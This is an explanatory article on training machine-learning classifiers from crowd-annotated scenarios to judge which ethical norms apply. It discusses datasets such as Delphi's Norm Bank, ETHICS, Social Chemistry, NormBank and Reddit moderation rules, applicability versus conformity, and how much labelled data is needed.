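# Training classifiers on crowd-annotated scenarios to decide which ethical norms apply

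## What the classifier does and why people train one

A norm classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a short written description of a situation and outputs a judgment about the ethical or social rules that apply to it. Researchers build one by collecting thousands or millions of descriptions, paying people to judge them, and fitting a language model to those judgments. They hope the model will then give sensible outputs for situations nobody judged. Large collections of everyday moral judgments appeared in 2020 and 2021. The best-known system built from them is Delphi, a 2021 research project from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described it in a 2025 journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

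A scenario is a description of a situation or action, often no longer than a phrase, such as Delphi's "helping a friend spread fake news." An annotator, usually a paid worker on an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, reads the scenario and records a judgment, which is called the label. Annotators often judge what somebody else does. In *Morality is Contextual* (2025), a study of human judgments on sixty scenarios about killing, lawbreaking and deception, participants by design evaluate a third party and do not have to work out how they would act themselves.

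A norm is a rule, shared in some group, about what people must, may or must not do in a kind of situation. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define a norm more strictly, as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that the others do too. This demand separates norms from habits. Queuing for coffee is a norm because people who queue expect others to queue, whereas putting milk in coffee is a habit because many people do it but nobody insists on it. Because the definition includes the context, someone who knows the instruction but not where it applies does not yet know the norm.

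### Applicability, conformity and verdict

When a man speaks loudly in a library that is on fire, one can ask whether the norm "be quiet in a library" applies, which is a question of applicability. If it does, one can ask whether his action follows it, which is a question of conformity. One can also skip both questions and ask whether he did wrong. The answer is a verdict, which doesn't specify a norm.

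When a man speaks loudly in a library on an ordinary afternoon, the quiet norm applies, he breaks it, and most people would call him rude. If he is warning people about a fire, annotators may excuse him for different reasons. One may think that the quiet norm applies only while the library is in use and lapses once the building burns, so he hasn't broken it. Another may think that the norm still applies and he breaks it, but that a stronger norm, to warn people who are in danger, outweighs it. Malle and colleagues would handle the second reading by giving each norm a strength, the degree to which the community demands it, and looking for the action that does the least damage to the stronger norms.

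Both annotators judge the action "acceptable", so a classifier that learns only from verdicts receives the same label from each. That label doesn't record which norm either annotator had in mind. Jiang and colleagues include this scenario among the sample inputs in their paper, alongside versions with an earthquake, a disused library and a speaker who has lied about the fire. The action is the same in every version, but the right label may differ.

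### One training step

Researchers train these classifiers by supervised learning. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to build ethics into machines, describes this as inferring a function from labelled examples. Researchers usually start from a language model already trained on a lot of ordinary text, so that it has usable representations of words like "library" and "fire" before moral training begins.

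Suppose annotators labeled the scenario "speaking loudly in a library" as "bad", choosing from bad, neutral and good. The model takes the text as numbers, passes them through its layers, and outputs a probability for each label, say 0.2 for bad, 0.5 for neutral and 0.3 for good. A loss function then measures the error as a single number. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, here −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If that probability were 1, the loss would be zero.

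The training program then calculates, for each adjustable number in the model (its weights), whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here L is the loss, w is the weight, and η is the learning rate, a small constant. If the classifier processes the same scenario again, it might now assign "bad" a probability of 0.21, with a loss of 1.56.

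Training adjusts the model in many small steps. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to flag violations such as killing or deception in text-based games. They used a learning rate of 0.00005, processed eight examples at a time and went through their training data five times. Delphi's training ran for 400,000 updates, with sixteen examples in each.

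The classifier uses the same weights for every scenario, so an update for the library also changes its outputs for cinemas, hospital wards and funerals. This allows the finished model to label scenarios that no annotator ever read. Training produces a function from scenarios to labels that is spread across all the weights, and nobody writes down a rule at any point in the process.

### Why learn norms from cases

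Instead of training a classifier, programmers can write the norms down, as they have for decades. Zhong and colleagues list systems that encode Kant's categorical imperative, the laws of war and the rules of the air. If a system states its principles in formal logic, a person can trace a conclusion back to the rule behind it. But somebody has to encode every relevant fact by hand, and Zhong and colleagues find few full implementations in real-life settings.

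The number of norms to encode is large because norms are specific to settings. Malle and colleagues asked people to state the prescriptions that hold in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms people mentioned applied to only one scene. In their account, features of the context activate a norm: the sight of a library brings up "be quiet", and garbage on the floor brings up "don't litter". These features include the place, the time of day, the kind of event, and who is present in what role. Malle and colleagues find it more plausible that people combine many partial cues into an overall estimate of which context they are in than that the features work as one long list of conditions that must all hold. A trained classifier can compute roughly that kind of function, which is very hard for a person to write out.

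The 95% figure comes from what Malle and colleagues call initial research, and it covers prescriptions but not prohibitions. It may also be too high, because people who are thinking about a jogging path will tend to word their norms for jogging paths, and one broad norm about making way for others could then be counted as several narrow ones. Even if the figure were much lower, a rule-writer would still have an enormous number of contexts to cover.

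One reason Jiang and colleagues give for training a classifier is that written rules are brittle. "Lying to protect my loved one's feelings" falls under both the norm against lying and the norm against hurting loved ones, and neither norm includes a way to weigh it against the other. They compare written moral rules to early artificial intelligence, in which researchers tried to state the rules of intelligence in logic. Those systems could not handle the variety of real inputs, whereas learning from large numbers of examples succeeded.

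Their other reason is that training on a large set of many people's judgments about simple, familiar scenarios relies less on the designers' own values. Anyone who writes the rules instead must decide which principles deserve consideration. Jiang and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed presenting varied cases to varied people and looking for patterns in their answers.

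The argument from brittleness applies more to formal logic than to written norms in general, because language models can now apply a principle written in plain words to a messy case. Mujtaba and colleagues mention constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its outputs using written principles. The argument about values holds in part, and Jiang and colleagues concede that some value-laden choices were unavoidable. Designers still pick the scenarios, the annotators and the possible labels, and Delphi's annotators were mainly educated white Americans. Zhong and colleagues also report an objection from Talat and colleagues, Delphi's most prominent academic critics, that a record of how people judge is not by itself a guide to how anyone should act, and that automating such judgments discourages needed debate about them.

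### From Guarini's network to Delphi

The idea of learning morality from cases is much older than the data that made it practical. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the programs Truth-Teller and SIROCCO compared ethical problems with one another or with stored precedents, but left the conclusion to a human. Churchland (1998) sketched moral knowledge and moral learning in neural-network terms. Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, built a small neural network that classified moral cases with no principles in its input. He was testing a suggestion by Jonathan Dancy, a moral particularist. Particularists deny that morality is best understood in terms of principles (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, 2016). Guarini found that nontrivial classification might be possible but that reclassifying cases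 was more of a problem. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, describes a network from the same line of work, with eight input units, 24 hidden units and a single output for permissible or impermissible. In each of its 326 cases, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die, usually with a motive or consequence attached ("to make money", "in self defense"). The network classified one of the killings as impermissible even though its internal representation of that case was closer to the permissible cases. In 2017, Howard and Muntean presented networks that learned from a lifeboat dilemma.

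Delphi applies the same basic method to a much larger training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, which holds 1.7 million question-and-answer items. Jiang and colleagues took the items from four existing datasets and converted them to one format.

| Source dataset | What it contains | Items in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Everyday situations with short written rules of thumb | 1.5 million |
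| Moral Stories | Short narratives with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Online posts with notes on the bias they imply | 28,000 |
| ETHICS (part) | Short scenarios with a clear-cut judgment | 21,000 |

Almost nine in ten items therefore come from Social Chemistry. The total also overstates the number of separate human judgments, because Jiang and colleagues enlarged the data by rewriting it. They negated rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and trained the model to label each original "agree" and its negation "disagree". They also turned statements into questions, added background details to bare actions, and varied the punctuation and capitalization so that the model would handle untidy input.

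The classifier is built on UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-weight language model T5-11B that had already been trained on common-sense questions. Training it on the Norm Bank took about 72 hours. It accepts a phrase, a statement or a question, and returns a class and a few words of text. For example, it returns "wrong" for killing a bear, "okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

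These outputs are verdicts. An answer like "it is rude" hints at the kind of norm involved, but Delphi does not say which norm it is or whether some other norm gave way to it. (Jiang and colleagues also built a hybrid version that adds explicit moral rules.)

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi's predictions matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time on test items held out from training. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 matched the labels 60.2% of the time and GPT-4 79.5%. With examples, GPT-3 rose to 82.8%. Both GPT models are now several generations old.

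The paper does not make entirely clear what the 92.8% measures. The main text presents it as agreement with existing labels, but according to the results caption, human annotators evaluated 1,000 sampled test items. According to the methods section, three workers per item judged whether Delphi's answer was plausible, which is a looser standard than matching a label. The held-out items also came from the same four datasets as the training items and were rewritten in the same way. The figure is therefore good evidence that Delphi predicts what this population of annotators would accept for this style of scenario, and much weaker evidence about anything else. Accuracy rose as the training set grew, and Delphi also learned social biases from its data.

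### Uses in games and dialogue

In most applications the classifier is part of a larger system and restrains what it does. Researchers have tested this approach mostly in text adventure games, because the scoring often ignores or even rewards theft and violence. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) annotated 25 of these games and connected a game-playing agent to a classifier they had trained on part of ETHICS. The agent estimated the future reward from each possible action. Whenever the classifier's immorality score for an action passed a threshold, the program subtracted 10 from that estimate, which in effect banned the action.

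Immoral behaviour per percentage point of progress fell by 39%, from 0.85 to 0.52. Progress hardly changed, though both agents earned less than 4% of the available score. The classifier was weak, with 63.4% accuracy on a hard test set. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced it with the games' own annotations, immoral behaviour per point of progress fell to 0.04. So most of the remaining immoral behaviour came from the classifier's mistakes, not the steering method.

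Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, used Delphi in the same games. Running an 11-billion-parameter model at every move would have taken too much computation, so they trained a model about a hundred times smaller to propose actions, giving less weight to training examples that Delphi rated as bad. Harmful behaviour was 25% less frequent than with strong earlier methods, and performance in the games improved by 4%.

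Mujtaba and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each kind of violation, with an average accuracy of 88.8%, and blended its output with the agent's own preferences during play:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_classifier(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a. At α = 0 the agent plays as it did before, and at α = 1 the classifier alone determines its choices. On a scale where a randomly acting agent scores 100, killing fell from 162 to 50 at α = 1. The agent's game score also fell, from 29.7 to 11.9, which is about what random play earns (12.0), as expected when the game's rewards no longer influence its choices. At α = 0.5 the agent scored 15.6 in the game, but killing was still at 101.

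In dialogue systems, the classifier detects troubling messages and helps shape the reply. For *ProsocialDialog*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) collected 58,000 conversations in which one speaker says something problematic and the other responds constructively. They used these conversations to train Canary, a module that takes a conversation and outputs a safety label and a written rule of thumb, such as that it is wrong to call 911 just for fun. One of Canary's three variants had first been trained on Delphi's Norm Bank. A chatbot can base its reply on the rule, and in the researchers' tests this made the replies of existing language models significantly more prosocial. They kept Canary separate from the chatbot so that developers can update Canary when social norms change without retraining the chatbot.

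## Deciding what the classifier should output

Delphi returns a verdict, whereas Canary returns a safety label and a written rule. Designers have to choose the output format before they collect labels, because it determines what annotators must record and what a user can later check. The table shows four common formats applied to the scenario "speaking loudly in a library to warn people about a fire", where s stands for a scenario and n for a norm.

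| Format | Function | Output for the library fire | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | f(s) → wrong or acceptable | Acceptable | Whether people agree with the verdict |
| Fixed list of K norms | f(s) → (y₁, …, y_K), each 1 (yes) or 0 (no) | Be quiet in a library: 1; warn people in danger: 1; do not lie: 0 | Misses and false alarms for each listed norm |
| Scenario-norm pair | f(s, n) → applies or does not apply | For "be quiet in a library": applies | Any norm the user writes, including new ones |
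| Free text | f(s) → r, a sentence | "You should warn people who are in danger." | Whether readers find the rule relevant |

An annotator who thinks the norm of keeping quiet stops applying in a fire would enter 0 for it instead of 1. A list or a pair score therefore records which norms the annotator thought applied, which a verdict does not.

A classifier with a fixed list of norms can't output one that the designers left out, and adding a norm means collecting new labels and training again. If the classifier instead takes a scenario and a norm as input, a user can add a norm by typing it, but somebody must supply the candidate norms, and the model has to run once for each.

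Free text needs no candidates. The model writes the sentence r piece by piece, and the probability of the whole sentence is a product:

p(r | s) = p(r₁ | s) × p(r₂ | r₁, s) × p(r₃ | r₁, r₂, s) × …

People can word the same norm in many ways, so no answer key can list every correct output. If the model's sentence leaves out a norm, a user also can't tell whether the model rejected that norm or just mentioned a different one.

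Designers also have to define what "yes" means. Let a be 1 if a norm applies and 0 if it does not, and let c be 1 if the action conforms to the norm and 0 if it breaks it. Many researchers train classifiers to detect violations, which combine the two:

v = a × (1 − c)

A violation (v = 1) requires a norm that applies and an action that breaks it. When v = 0, either the norm does not apply or it applies and the person follows it. Someone who wants to know which norms apply to a situation therefore needs the applicability label, a, and cannot recover it from v.

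### ETHICS: judgments without a named norm

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples. One of its five parts contains plain verdicts, and the questions in the other four come from moral theories.

| Part of ETHICS | What the model reads | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | A first-person account of an action | Clearly wrong or not |
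| Justice | A reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves | Reasonable or unreasonable |
| Deontology (duties) | A request and an excuse, or a role and a supposed duty | Reasonable or unreasonable |
| Virtue ethics | A scenario and a character trait | The trait fits or does not |
| Utilitarianism | A scenario | A number for how pleasant it is |

The deontology part comes closest to testing whether a norm applies. One character asks, "Could you walk my dog now?", and the model classifies replies, such as "The dog had a walk 30 minutes ago" or "The neighbours don't walk theirs." In effect, it decides whether the duty created by the request still holds, but it doesn't have to identify that duty because the request already states it.

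For the utilitarian part, workers ranked pairs of scenarios by pleasantness, and the model learned a score U(s) from the rankings. If s₁ is the more pleasant scenario of a pair, the loss is

−ln σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The loss is about 0.13 if the model scores s₁ two points above s₂, and about 2.13 if it scores s₁ two points below. Since training uses only differences between scores, a user can check the order of two scenarios but not whether a score of 15 is correct. Even the order was sometimes wrong. One trained model gave "I won $100,000" a score of 15.2 and "I won $101,000" a score of 14.9.

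Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left ambiguous dilemmas out of ETHICS. The dataset labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, even though a firefighter might have good reason to do it. Excluding ambiguous cases makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves few training examples in which a familiar norm doesn't apply or is overridden. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset, has the same five categories as ETHICS.

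### Social Chemistry 101 and NormBank

In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) chose free text as the output. They collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, a set of short stories and the Dear Abby advice column. Workers wrote one to five rules of thumb for each situation, 292,000 in total. Each rule combines a judgment with an action, as in "It's rude to run the blender at 5am."

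For the situation "punching a friend who stole from me", the rules are that it is unacceptable to injure a person, that people should not steal, that it is bad to betray a friend, and that it is OK to want revenge. The rules about injury and revenge concern the narrator, and those about theft and betrayal concern the friend. A single verdict on this scenario would not cover the friend's conduct. Workers also broke the rules down into twelve attributes, including who should follow the rule, how many people would agree with it, and whether the action is legal.

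Forbes and colleagues then trained language models to write rules for new situations and asked people to rate how relevant the rules were, from 1 to 3. Rules from the T5 model scored 2.78, against 1.25 for rules picked at random and 2.00 for rules copied from the most similar training situation. But T5 scored only 10.8 out of 100 on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap in wording with the annotators' rules. Most of its rules were relevant but worded differently from the annotators' rules, so evaluating free-text output requires human judges.

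The dataset also has no negative examples of applicability, because workers wrote down only the rules that a situation brought to mind. To train a pair classifier on it, researchers have to create the negatives, for instance by pairing a situation with a rule written for a different one, and some of those rules will happen to apply.

NormBank, which Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) presented in *NORMBANK*, states the conditions under which a behaviour is normal and leaves the norm itself unnamed. The function is

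f(b, C) → expected, okay or unexpected

where b is a behaviour and C is a set of constraints on the setting, the surroundings, and people's roles, attributes and other behaviour. Annotators received a behaviour and a setting, and described circumstances that would make each label correct. The result is 155,000 entries. Drinking coffee in a café, for example, is normal for a customer but not for a barista at work.

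Two constraints together can change a judgment that neither changes alone. It is usually fine to drink soda while working, and it is fine for a waiter to drink soda, but a waiter should not drink soda while working. Because the constraints are part of the input, a user can change one and see whether the label changes.

The labels are less precise. "Expected" covers both what duty requires and what people are very likely to do, so it merges norms with habits. Queuing for coffee and putting milk in it could both get this label. "Okay" covers both what people are allowed to do and what they are moderately likely to do.

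Ziems and colleagues trained several classifiers on NormBank and tested them on combinations of setting and behaviour that were not in the training data. The best reached an F1 of 72.1 out of 100, a score that combines precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true positives that it finds). But when other workers reviewed a sample of the human-written entries, they judged only about half to be fully correct, so the score measures how well the classifier predicts labels that other people often dispute.

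### Which community rule does a comment break?

Content moderation provides labels from people who name norms as part of their work. Reddit communities write their own rules, and volunteer moderators who remove a comment often cite the rule it broke. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) used these citations as labels in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*. They collected 20,000 removed comments and 32,000 comments that moderators had left up in the same discussions.

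The communities had about 25,000 rules between them, far too many for a fixed list, so Park and colleagues sorted the rules into nine types, such as incivility, harassment, spam and off-topic content. They trained a separate yes/no classifier for each type, because a comment can break several rules at once. The best model had an average F1 of 78.64 across the types, about 50% higher than baselines that ignored context. Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, missed 42% of all violations, partly because many removed comments break rules about format or topic without being toxic.

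Adding the community's name as an input helped the classifier most with harassment. In a forum for World of Warcraft Classic players, moderators removed an insult under the rule "Be civil and respectful". Given only the comment, the classifier labelled it harassment, which is a fair description, but none of the forum's eight rules was specifically about harassment. Given the community's name as well, it labelled the comment incivility. The norm a moderator will apply therefore depends on the community's written rules as well as on what the comment says.

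Park and colleagues also built a pair classifier, which reads a comment together with the exact text of a rule. For some of the negative examples, they paired a removed comment with a random other rule from the same community, such as a comment with a referral code and the rule "No Politics". This model can accept rules outside its training data. Its F1 is not directly comparable with 78.64, because the test paired every comment with every rule of its community. In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) trained small models that read a community's whole rule list and select one rule. Their multiple-choice version outperformed the classifiers from 2021.

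Choosing one rule from a list is a different task from answering yes or no for each. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, write the single choice as y ∈ {0, 1, …, m}, where 0 means that the comment breaks no rule and any other number identifies the broken rule. This output can be scored both for detecting a violation and for identifying the right rule, and the two scores can differ widely. On a test with 41 Facebook policies on hate speech, a model called Laya flagged every violating sentence but was exactly right on only 6.2% of all test sentences. A stronger model, Jev, caught 98.2% of violations and was exactly right on 29.4% of all sentences, or 51.6% when it was also given five similar cases that had already been decided.

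The task remains hard for large general models. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 13,371 rule violations from 1,989 Reddit communities with a compliant comment from the same discussion, so a baseline that always answers "no rules broken" is right half the time. GPT-5.2 was right about 58% of the time. It did best on widely shared norms such as civility (69%) and fell below the baseline on rules about relevance (44%), which depend on each community's purpose.

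Some of these errors may come from the single-choice format. In one example, a commenter accuses another user of working for a property owner and calls the owner a "right wing a-hole". The moderator cited a rule against calling people paid shills, and GPT-5.2 chose "Respect other redditors". Both rules plausibly apply, but only one answer counts as correct. Kachwala and colleagues also discarded about 174,000 moderator comments that resembled more than one rule, and Mazzoni and Failla removed 175 sentences that broke several policies. A single-choice format tends to exclude situations where several norms apply to one action, and in those situations a user most needs to know which norm the classifier picked.

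All these moderation labels record violations. If a comment did not break a rule, they do not show whether the rule applied to it.

### The NormAd-ETI audit

A November 2026 audit of the NormAd-ETI test measured applicability and conformity separately. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) introduced the test in *NormAd*. They used GPT-4 to turn etiquette norms from 75 countries into short stories, and labelled each story Yes if the character follows the norm, No if the character breaks it, and Neutral if neither is the case. For Neutral stories, they took the norm from a different cultural region. In one, Maria arrives early, greets her host and thanks her before leaving, while the accompanying rule is about dressing neatly, which is unrelated to the story.

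Models receive each story with one of three kinds of context: the rule itself, a country plus an abstract value such as respect for the host's time, or the country alone. They then label the action's acceptability as Yes, No or Neither. The test does not specify whether "Neither" means the norm does not apply or the case is unclear.

Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, gave this question to five small open models and two frontier models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). For all 2,615 stories, they also asked separately whether the norm bears on the action. For the 1,818 stories where it does, they asked only whether the action is acceptable.

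They scored both questions with Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For applicability, sensitivity is the share of Neutral stories for which the model correctly answers "does not apply". Specificity is the share of the other stories for which it correctly answers "applies". J is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses. Accuracy would be misleading because a model that always answers "applies" would be right for the 69.5% of stories in which the norm applies. Its J would be 0, since its sensitivity would be 0 and its specificity 1. For conformity, J similarly measures how well the model separates Yes stories from No stories.

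The table gives averages over the seven models.

| Context shown | Accuracy on the original question | Share of Neutral stories recognised | Applicability (J) | Conformity (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 0.784 | 0.470 | 0.629 | 0.876 |
| Country and value | 0.612 | 0.141 | 0.237 | 0.679 |
| Country only | 0.546 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.534 |

Given only the country, the models had an accuracy of 0.546 on the original question. They were right on about 76% of the Yes and No stories but only about 5% of the Neutral ones. The overall accuracy obscures how badly they did on Neutral stories because 69.5% of the stories were Yes or No (0.695 × 0.76 + 0.305 × 0.05 ≈ 0.54).

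The drop to 0.045 reflects the test's design more than the models' ability. A story is Neutral because of the rule that accompanies it, and the country-only version leaves that rule out. The country shown with a Neutral story is also incidental. Maria's story came from Austria, but the models saw "Peru". Peru presumably has norms about greeting a host, so "applies" is a reasonable answer, yet the test marks it wrong. Singh and colleagues similarly say that the prompt leaves the question underdetermined. The scores with the rule included are a fairer measure of ability, and there too applicability (0.629) was clearly weaker than conformity (0.876).

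In the audit, Singh and colleagues also tested whether models confuse "does not apply" with "is wrong". The rule applies equally to Yes stories and No stories, so a model should answer "does not apply" equally rarely for both. They subtracted the rate for Yes stories from the rate for No stories and called the difference the conflation gap. With the rule shown, the gap averaged 37.8 percentage points for the small open models and −0.6 for the frontier models. The small models often answered that the rule didn't apply when a character had broken it.

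Among the small models, three had gaps of 55 to 60 points, while the two Qwen models had gaps of 6 and 11. When one of the three, Gemma-4B, wrote a short rationale before answering, its gap fell from 56.0 to 15.2. The frontier models had only one statistically significant gap, of −4.1 points for GPT-5.6 in the country-only condition, where the question is poorly defined. The audit included only two frontier models, so it cannot show whether size, training or something else explains the difference.

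Singh and colleagues conclude that no single question can replace the two separate ones, but a well-written single question did better in their results than this suggests. When the prompt defined all three options and showed the rule, the models recognised 73% of Neutral stories instead of 47%, and accuracy on Yes and No stories stayed at about 93%. The J for applicability was then 0.68, slightly higher than the 0.629 from the separate question. Other rewordings introduced new errors. With a four-option version, the models recognised 69% of Neutral stories in the country-only condition, but they also called the norm irrelevant in 59% of the stories where it applied.

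Designers can use one question or two, as long as they define every answer and score applicability and conformity separately. For a new dataset, this means recording whether each candidate norm applies to a scenario and, only if it does, whether the scenario conforms to it. A single combined label or score can hide a classifier's mistakes about which norms apply.

The audit tested only prompted models, so applying its findings to classifiers trained on the labels or to human annotators is an inference. The existing evidence on annotators is fairly reassuring. Rao and colleagues had two graduate students label 480 of the original stories with the rule in view, and the students got 98% of the Neutral ones right. Paid workers answering a vaguer question might do worse.

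Limited evidence suggests that applicability is harder for trained models too. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) describes a model trained to score whether a value is relevant to a situation separately from whether it supports or opposes the action. Crowdworkers judged 92.0% of the support-or-oppose labels from its 3-billion-weight version to be correct, but its relevance scores correlated at only 0.30 with the share of people who considered a value relevant. The two measures are on different scales, and people may disagree more about relevance, which would lower the correlation even for a good model.

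## How many annotated scenarios are needed

If annotators record whether each candidate norm applies, every norm needs training scenarios where it applies, similar ones where it doesn't, and some where an unusual fact suspends it. A few thousand scenarios may contain enough of each kind for a common norm such as "don't lie", but many norms come up far less often.

### Contexts, exceptions and rare norms

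Suppose whether a norm applies depends on yes-or-no features of the situation, such as whether the library is open, whether there is a fire, and whether the speaker is telling the truth. Three features can combine in 2³ = 8 ways, and 20 features in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. If every combination could have a different label, annotators would have to label all of them.

Real norms are more regular than that. If each feature only raises or lowers a total score by a fixed amount, a classifier with 20 features has to learn just 21 numbers, one for each feature and one for the starting score. Joint effects for every pair of features would add 190 numbers, and joint effects for every group of three would add another 1,140. The amount of data needed therefore depends largely on how often features interact.

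Exceptions are interactions of this kind. Mowing the lawn is fine and mowing it late at night is rude, but mowing it late at night is fine for someone who lives in the middle of nowhere. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the Delphi article, reports that both Delphi and GPT-3 disapproved of mowing at night but only Delphi recognised the exception. Nobody could derive that exception from the two simpler cases alone, so a classifier needs either examples of it or some general knowledge about noise and neighbours.

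Rarity makes this harder. If a norm applies to a share p of scenarios, a random sample of n scenarios contains n × p positive cases on average. For a norm that applies to one scenario in 5,000, a million random scenarios yield

1,000,000 × 1/5,000 = 200 positive cases

with a standard deviation of about 14. If each judgment takes 20 seconds, labelling the million takes about 5,600 hours of work, and 99.98% of the labels will be "does not apply".

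Two hundred positive cases are also too few to measure the classifier's detection rate precisely or to cover rare exceptions. Forbes and colleagues split Social Chemistry into 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing, and the same split here would leave 20 positive cases in the test set. If the classifier finds 16 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 56% and 94%. An exception that affects 1% of the norm's cases would appear about twice in the million scenarios, so collecting 200 examples of it would take 100 million random scenarios. Label errors further increase the number of scenarios needed.

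One in 5,000 is not an extreme figure. Of the 292,000 rules of thumb in Social Chemistry, 451 contain some form of the word "smoke". Forbes and colleagues print nine of these, chosen at random, on topics such as warning a coworker about smoking, accepting cigarettes from friends and smoking weed. Only one is against smoking inside. If that share is typical, the dataset has about 50 such rules for its 104,000 situations, or one for every 2,000. Nine rules are far too few for a precise estimate, but since nearly everyone knows this norm, many others must be rarer.

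### What targeted sampling saves and distorts

Researchers can search for scenarios where the norm is likely to apply instead of drawing them at random. Suppose they search for "library" and one in ten of the results involves the norm of keeping quiet. Annotators then need to label 2,000 scenarios to find 200 positive cases, compared with a million if the scenarios were drawn at random.

A search for the word "library" misses scenarios that don't contain it, such as someone taking a call in an archive reading room. A classifier trained on the results may learn to rely on that word, and a test set from the same search would not reveal the mistake.

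Targeted sampling also raises the proportion of positive cases. Suppose the classifier detects 90% of positive cases and raises a false alarm for 5% of negative ones. Among the 2,000 search results, it would raise 180 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so two alarms in three would be correct. Among a million random scenarios, it would raise 180 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 280 would be correct. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on random scenarios, because most have nothing to do with libraries, but it would have to fall to about 0.009% for two alarms in three to be correct.

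One remedy is to add random scenarios to the training data and label them all "does not apply" without reading them. For a norm this rare, only about two labels in 10,000 would be wrong.

Social Chemistry is a targeted sample. It takes 62,000 of its situations from two Reddit forums, one where people ask whether they behaved badly and one for confessions. Forbes and colleagues kept only the short-story sentences that were likely to mention two characters, and they used keywords to remove the worst of the hateful posts from the confessions.

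These sources are full of conflict, which gave workers plenty to write rules about. Typical situations include "not wanting to do household chores" and "banning my ex from my Spotify account". But people seldom ask a forum about norms that everybody follows without thinking, so a classifier trained on this data gets many examples about partners, friends and relatives, and probably far fewer about routine duties at work or in public places.

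### Delphi's learning curve

A learning curve shows how much accuracy improves as the training set grows. Jiang and colleagues measured one for Delphi by training on between 0.1% and 100% of the Norm Bank's 1.39 million training items. They also compared training on a random 1% of the items with training on a larger set of only simple scenarios. Both experiments used T5-large, a smaller relative of the model behind Delphi.

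| Training data | Approximate items | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of items | 1,400 | 86.9% | 13.1% |
| 1% of items, simple and complex | 14,000 | 89.7% | 10.3% |
| Simple scenarios only (7% of items) | 97,000 | 87.1% | 12.9% |
| All items | 1,390,000 | 93.2% | 6.8% |

Between the smallest set and the full one, the data grew a thousandfold and the error roughly halved. If the error falls as a power of the number of items, n, so that error ∝ n^(−β), then

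β = ln(13.1 / 6.8) / ln(1,000) ≈ 0.095

With this exponent, using ten times as much data reduces the error by about a fifth. The formula predicts an accuracy of 89.5% for 1% of the items, close to the measured 89.7%, although the two experiments may not be exactly comparable. If the trend continued, halving the error again would take more than a billion items, and mistakes in the labels might stop the improvement sooner.

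Most of the accuracy came from the first 1,400 items. So few examples can be enough because the language model has already learned a great deal from ordinary text. A baseline that always gives the most common answer is right on 50% of the Norm Bank's yes/no items and on 66.1% of its other judgments, when "good" and "neutral" count as one class.

Forbes and colleagues used Social Chemistry to test how much earlier training on text matters. They trained two copies of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, on the same annotated situations. One copy had already been trained on other text, and the other started from random weights. On a scale from 1 to 3, the first copy's rules scored 2.53 for relevance. The second copy's rules scored 1.37, hardly better than rules picked at random (1.25).

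Research on the internals of language models supports the same conclusion. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes an earlier result by Reblitz-Richardson, who used linear probes (simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input). The probes could tell moral text from neutral text at the earliest layer of OLMo-2, an open language model, and their accuracy levelled off early in pretraining. But this task is much easier than telling which norm applies, so the result shows only that the rough distinction is easy to learn.

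The learning curve also averages over all norms, so it gives very little information about rare ones. If a norm applies to one scenario in 5,000, a classifier that gets every one of those scenarios wrong loses only 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. A classifier with an overall error of 6.8% could be wrong every time on 340 such norms, if no two of them applied to the same scenario. Accuracy also varies widely with the type of question. The full Delphi model scored 98.0% on yes/no items, 93.5% when it only had to separate bad actions from the rest, and 80.4% when it had to choose between good, neutral and bad.

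### Simple and complex scenarios

In the table, 14,000 mixed items gave better results than 97,000 simple ones. Jiang and colleagues counted a scenario as simple if it contained none of a list of prepositions, conjunctions and adverbs that usually introduce context, such as "about", "but" and "when". "Ignoring" is simple by this test, but "ignoring a phone call from my friend during the working hours" is not.

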